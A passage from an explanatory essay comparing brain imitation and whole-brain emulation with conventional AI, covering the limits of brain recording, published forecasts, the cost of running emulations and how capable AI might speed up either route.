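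In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported a plan to do something similar for the human brain, using data that scientists will collect over five years. The article noted doubts about whether the model is feasible and how useful it would be. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned rounds of experiments, each adding another area of mental function. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced. The researchers record each person's brain activity with a powerful MRI scanner, which shows where it occurs, and separately with magnetic sensors, which show how it changes over time.

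Neither instrument comes close to showing individual synapses. Such a scanner works at a scale of roughly a cubic millimetre, and that much human cortex contains about 150 million synapses. The institute wants the model for research and for treating brain disorders, neither of which requires copying a particular person's brain.

Imitation can copy a person's memory only if the memory affects their brain activity or behaviour during the recording. Training a language model on a diary has the same limit. Byrnes gives the example of a childhood kiss that nobody recorded and he has not thought about since. The trace may still be in his synapses, but no recording of his adult brain would contain it.

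A volunteer who tried to recall everything, at one memory a minute, would cover 60,000 memories in 1,000 hours of brain recording, but could simply describe them to an interviewer instead. The recording would mostly add things that are hard to put into words, such as how quickly a familiar face catches the person's attention. It would still miss skills that nobody thought to test, such as how a surgeon would handle a rare emergency. It would also capture motives poorly, because they depend partly on hormones, hunger and pain, and on deep brain regions that are hard to record.

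A trained network can fill all these gaps with plausible behaviour, but the result would be a simulation of the person, not an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a copy that acts just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly drifts away from human behaviour, because it learns by rules that no human brain uses. Such a copy would seem human in a short conversation but would fail as a colleague over a longer period.

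Imitation may not help the generic route much either. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work. If the sceptics are right, a laboratory could build an excellent digital twin and still know no more about the brain's learning rules.

### AI that copies no brain

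Both routes also face competition from AI that is not modelled closely on any brain and was built without a connectome, a scanned brain or an infant's drives. As of December 2026, the strongest of these systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

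Forecasters expected roughly this order, though few considered neuromorphic AI separately. In The Conversation, Bostrom cited a survey of AI researchers, and Mandelbaum cited an estimate Sandberg made the same year. Koene gave his forecast to Muehlhauser.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, cited in 2014 | Machines that can do most human jobs, by any method | 50% chance by 2050 |
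| Sandberg, 2014 | Whole-brain emulation | 50% chance by 2064 |
| Koene, 2014 | A first draft of a fly brain emulation | About 2029 to 2031 at the earliest |
| Schons | First human brain emulation | Late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years later |
| Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 | Human brain emulation | Around 2125 (median) |

Schons's date for emulating a human brain is optimistic by his own account and assumes that researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons. Even so, it puts human emulation about two decades away at the earliest, while AI that copies no brain already does a good deal of skilled work.

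An emulation would also be expensive to run. A fairly detailed one might need 10,000 to 40,000 graphics processors. With 20,000 of them, each rented for $2 an hour, one emulated person working at normal speed would cost $40,000 an hour, while a human expert might charge $200. If a copy of a leading AI model needed 16 processors, those 20,000 processors could run 1,250 copies. Better software could make emulations much cheaper, but it would probably make other AI cheaper too.

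A neuromorphic AI could leave out most of the biological detail and might cost far less than an emulation. It would still have to do something that existing systems can't do, or can't do as well, perhaps learning from as little experience as a child needs. Schons suggests a different use for emulations, as scientific instruments. Researchers could use them to study nature's computational solutions and apply these elsewhere, or to try some experiments before doing them on living brains.

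### How such AI could speed up either route

AI already does much of the neuron tracing, and more capable systems could help with nearly all the other work done on a computer, which includes most of the work on the generic route. They could propose learning rules, test them in small networks, search the neuroscience literature for missing drives and act as parents and teachers in a simulated childhood. Some experiments on living brains would still be necessary, but a failed design would waste only computing time.

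Emulation involves more physical work, which is harder to speed up with better software. At present speeds, scanning a human brain in three months would take about 760,000 microscopes. AI might design faster microscopes, but someone would still have to build them. Lab-grown nerve cells also need months to mature before researchers can use them to test a neuron model.

Even if an AI could do all the thinking instantly, researchers might still need two three-month rounds of experiments on cultured neurons to find and check the rules by which neurons change. They would want to emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. The mouse emulation might take another three months, and the human scan three more. The project would then last a year even if nothing went wrong and the microscopes were ready when needed. A mistake in the mouse emulation would add months.

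Very capable AI would therefore probably speed up both routes but leave the generic one ahead. It would also weaken the commercial case for finishing either, since a company that owned such an AI could already use it for most of the work it might have wanted from a brain-based mind.
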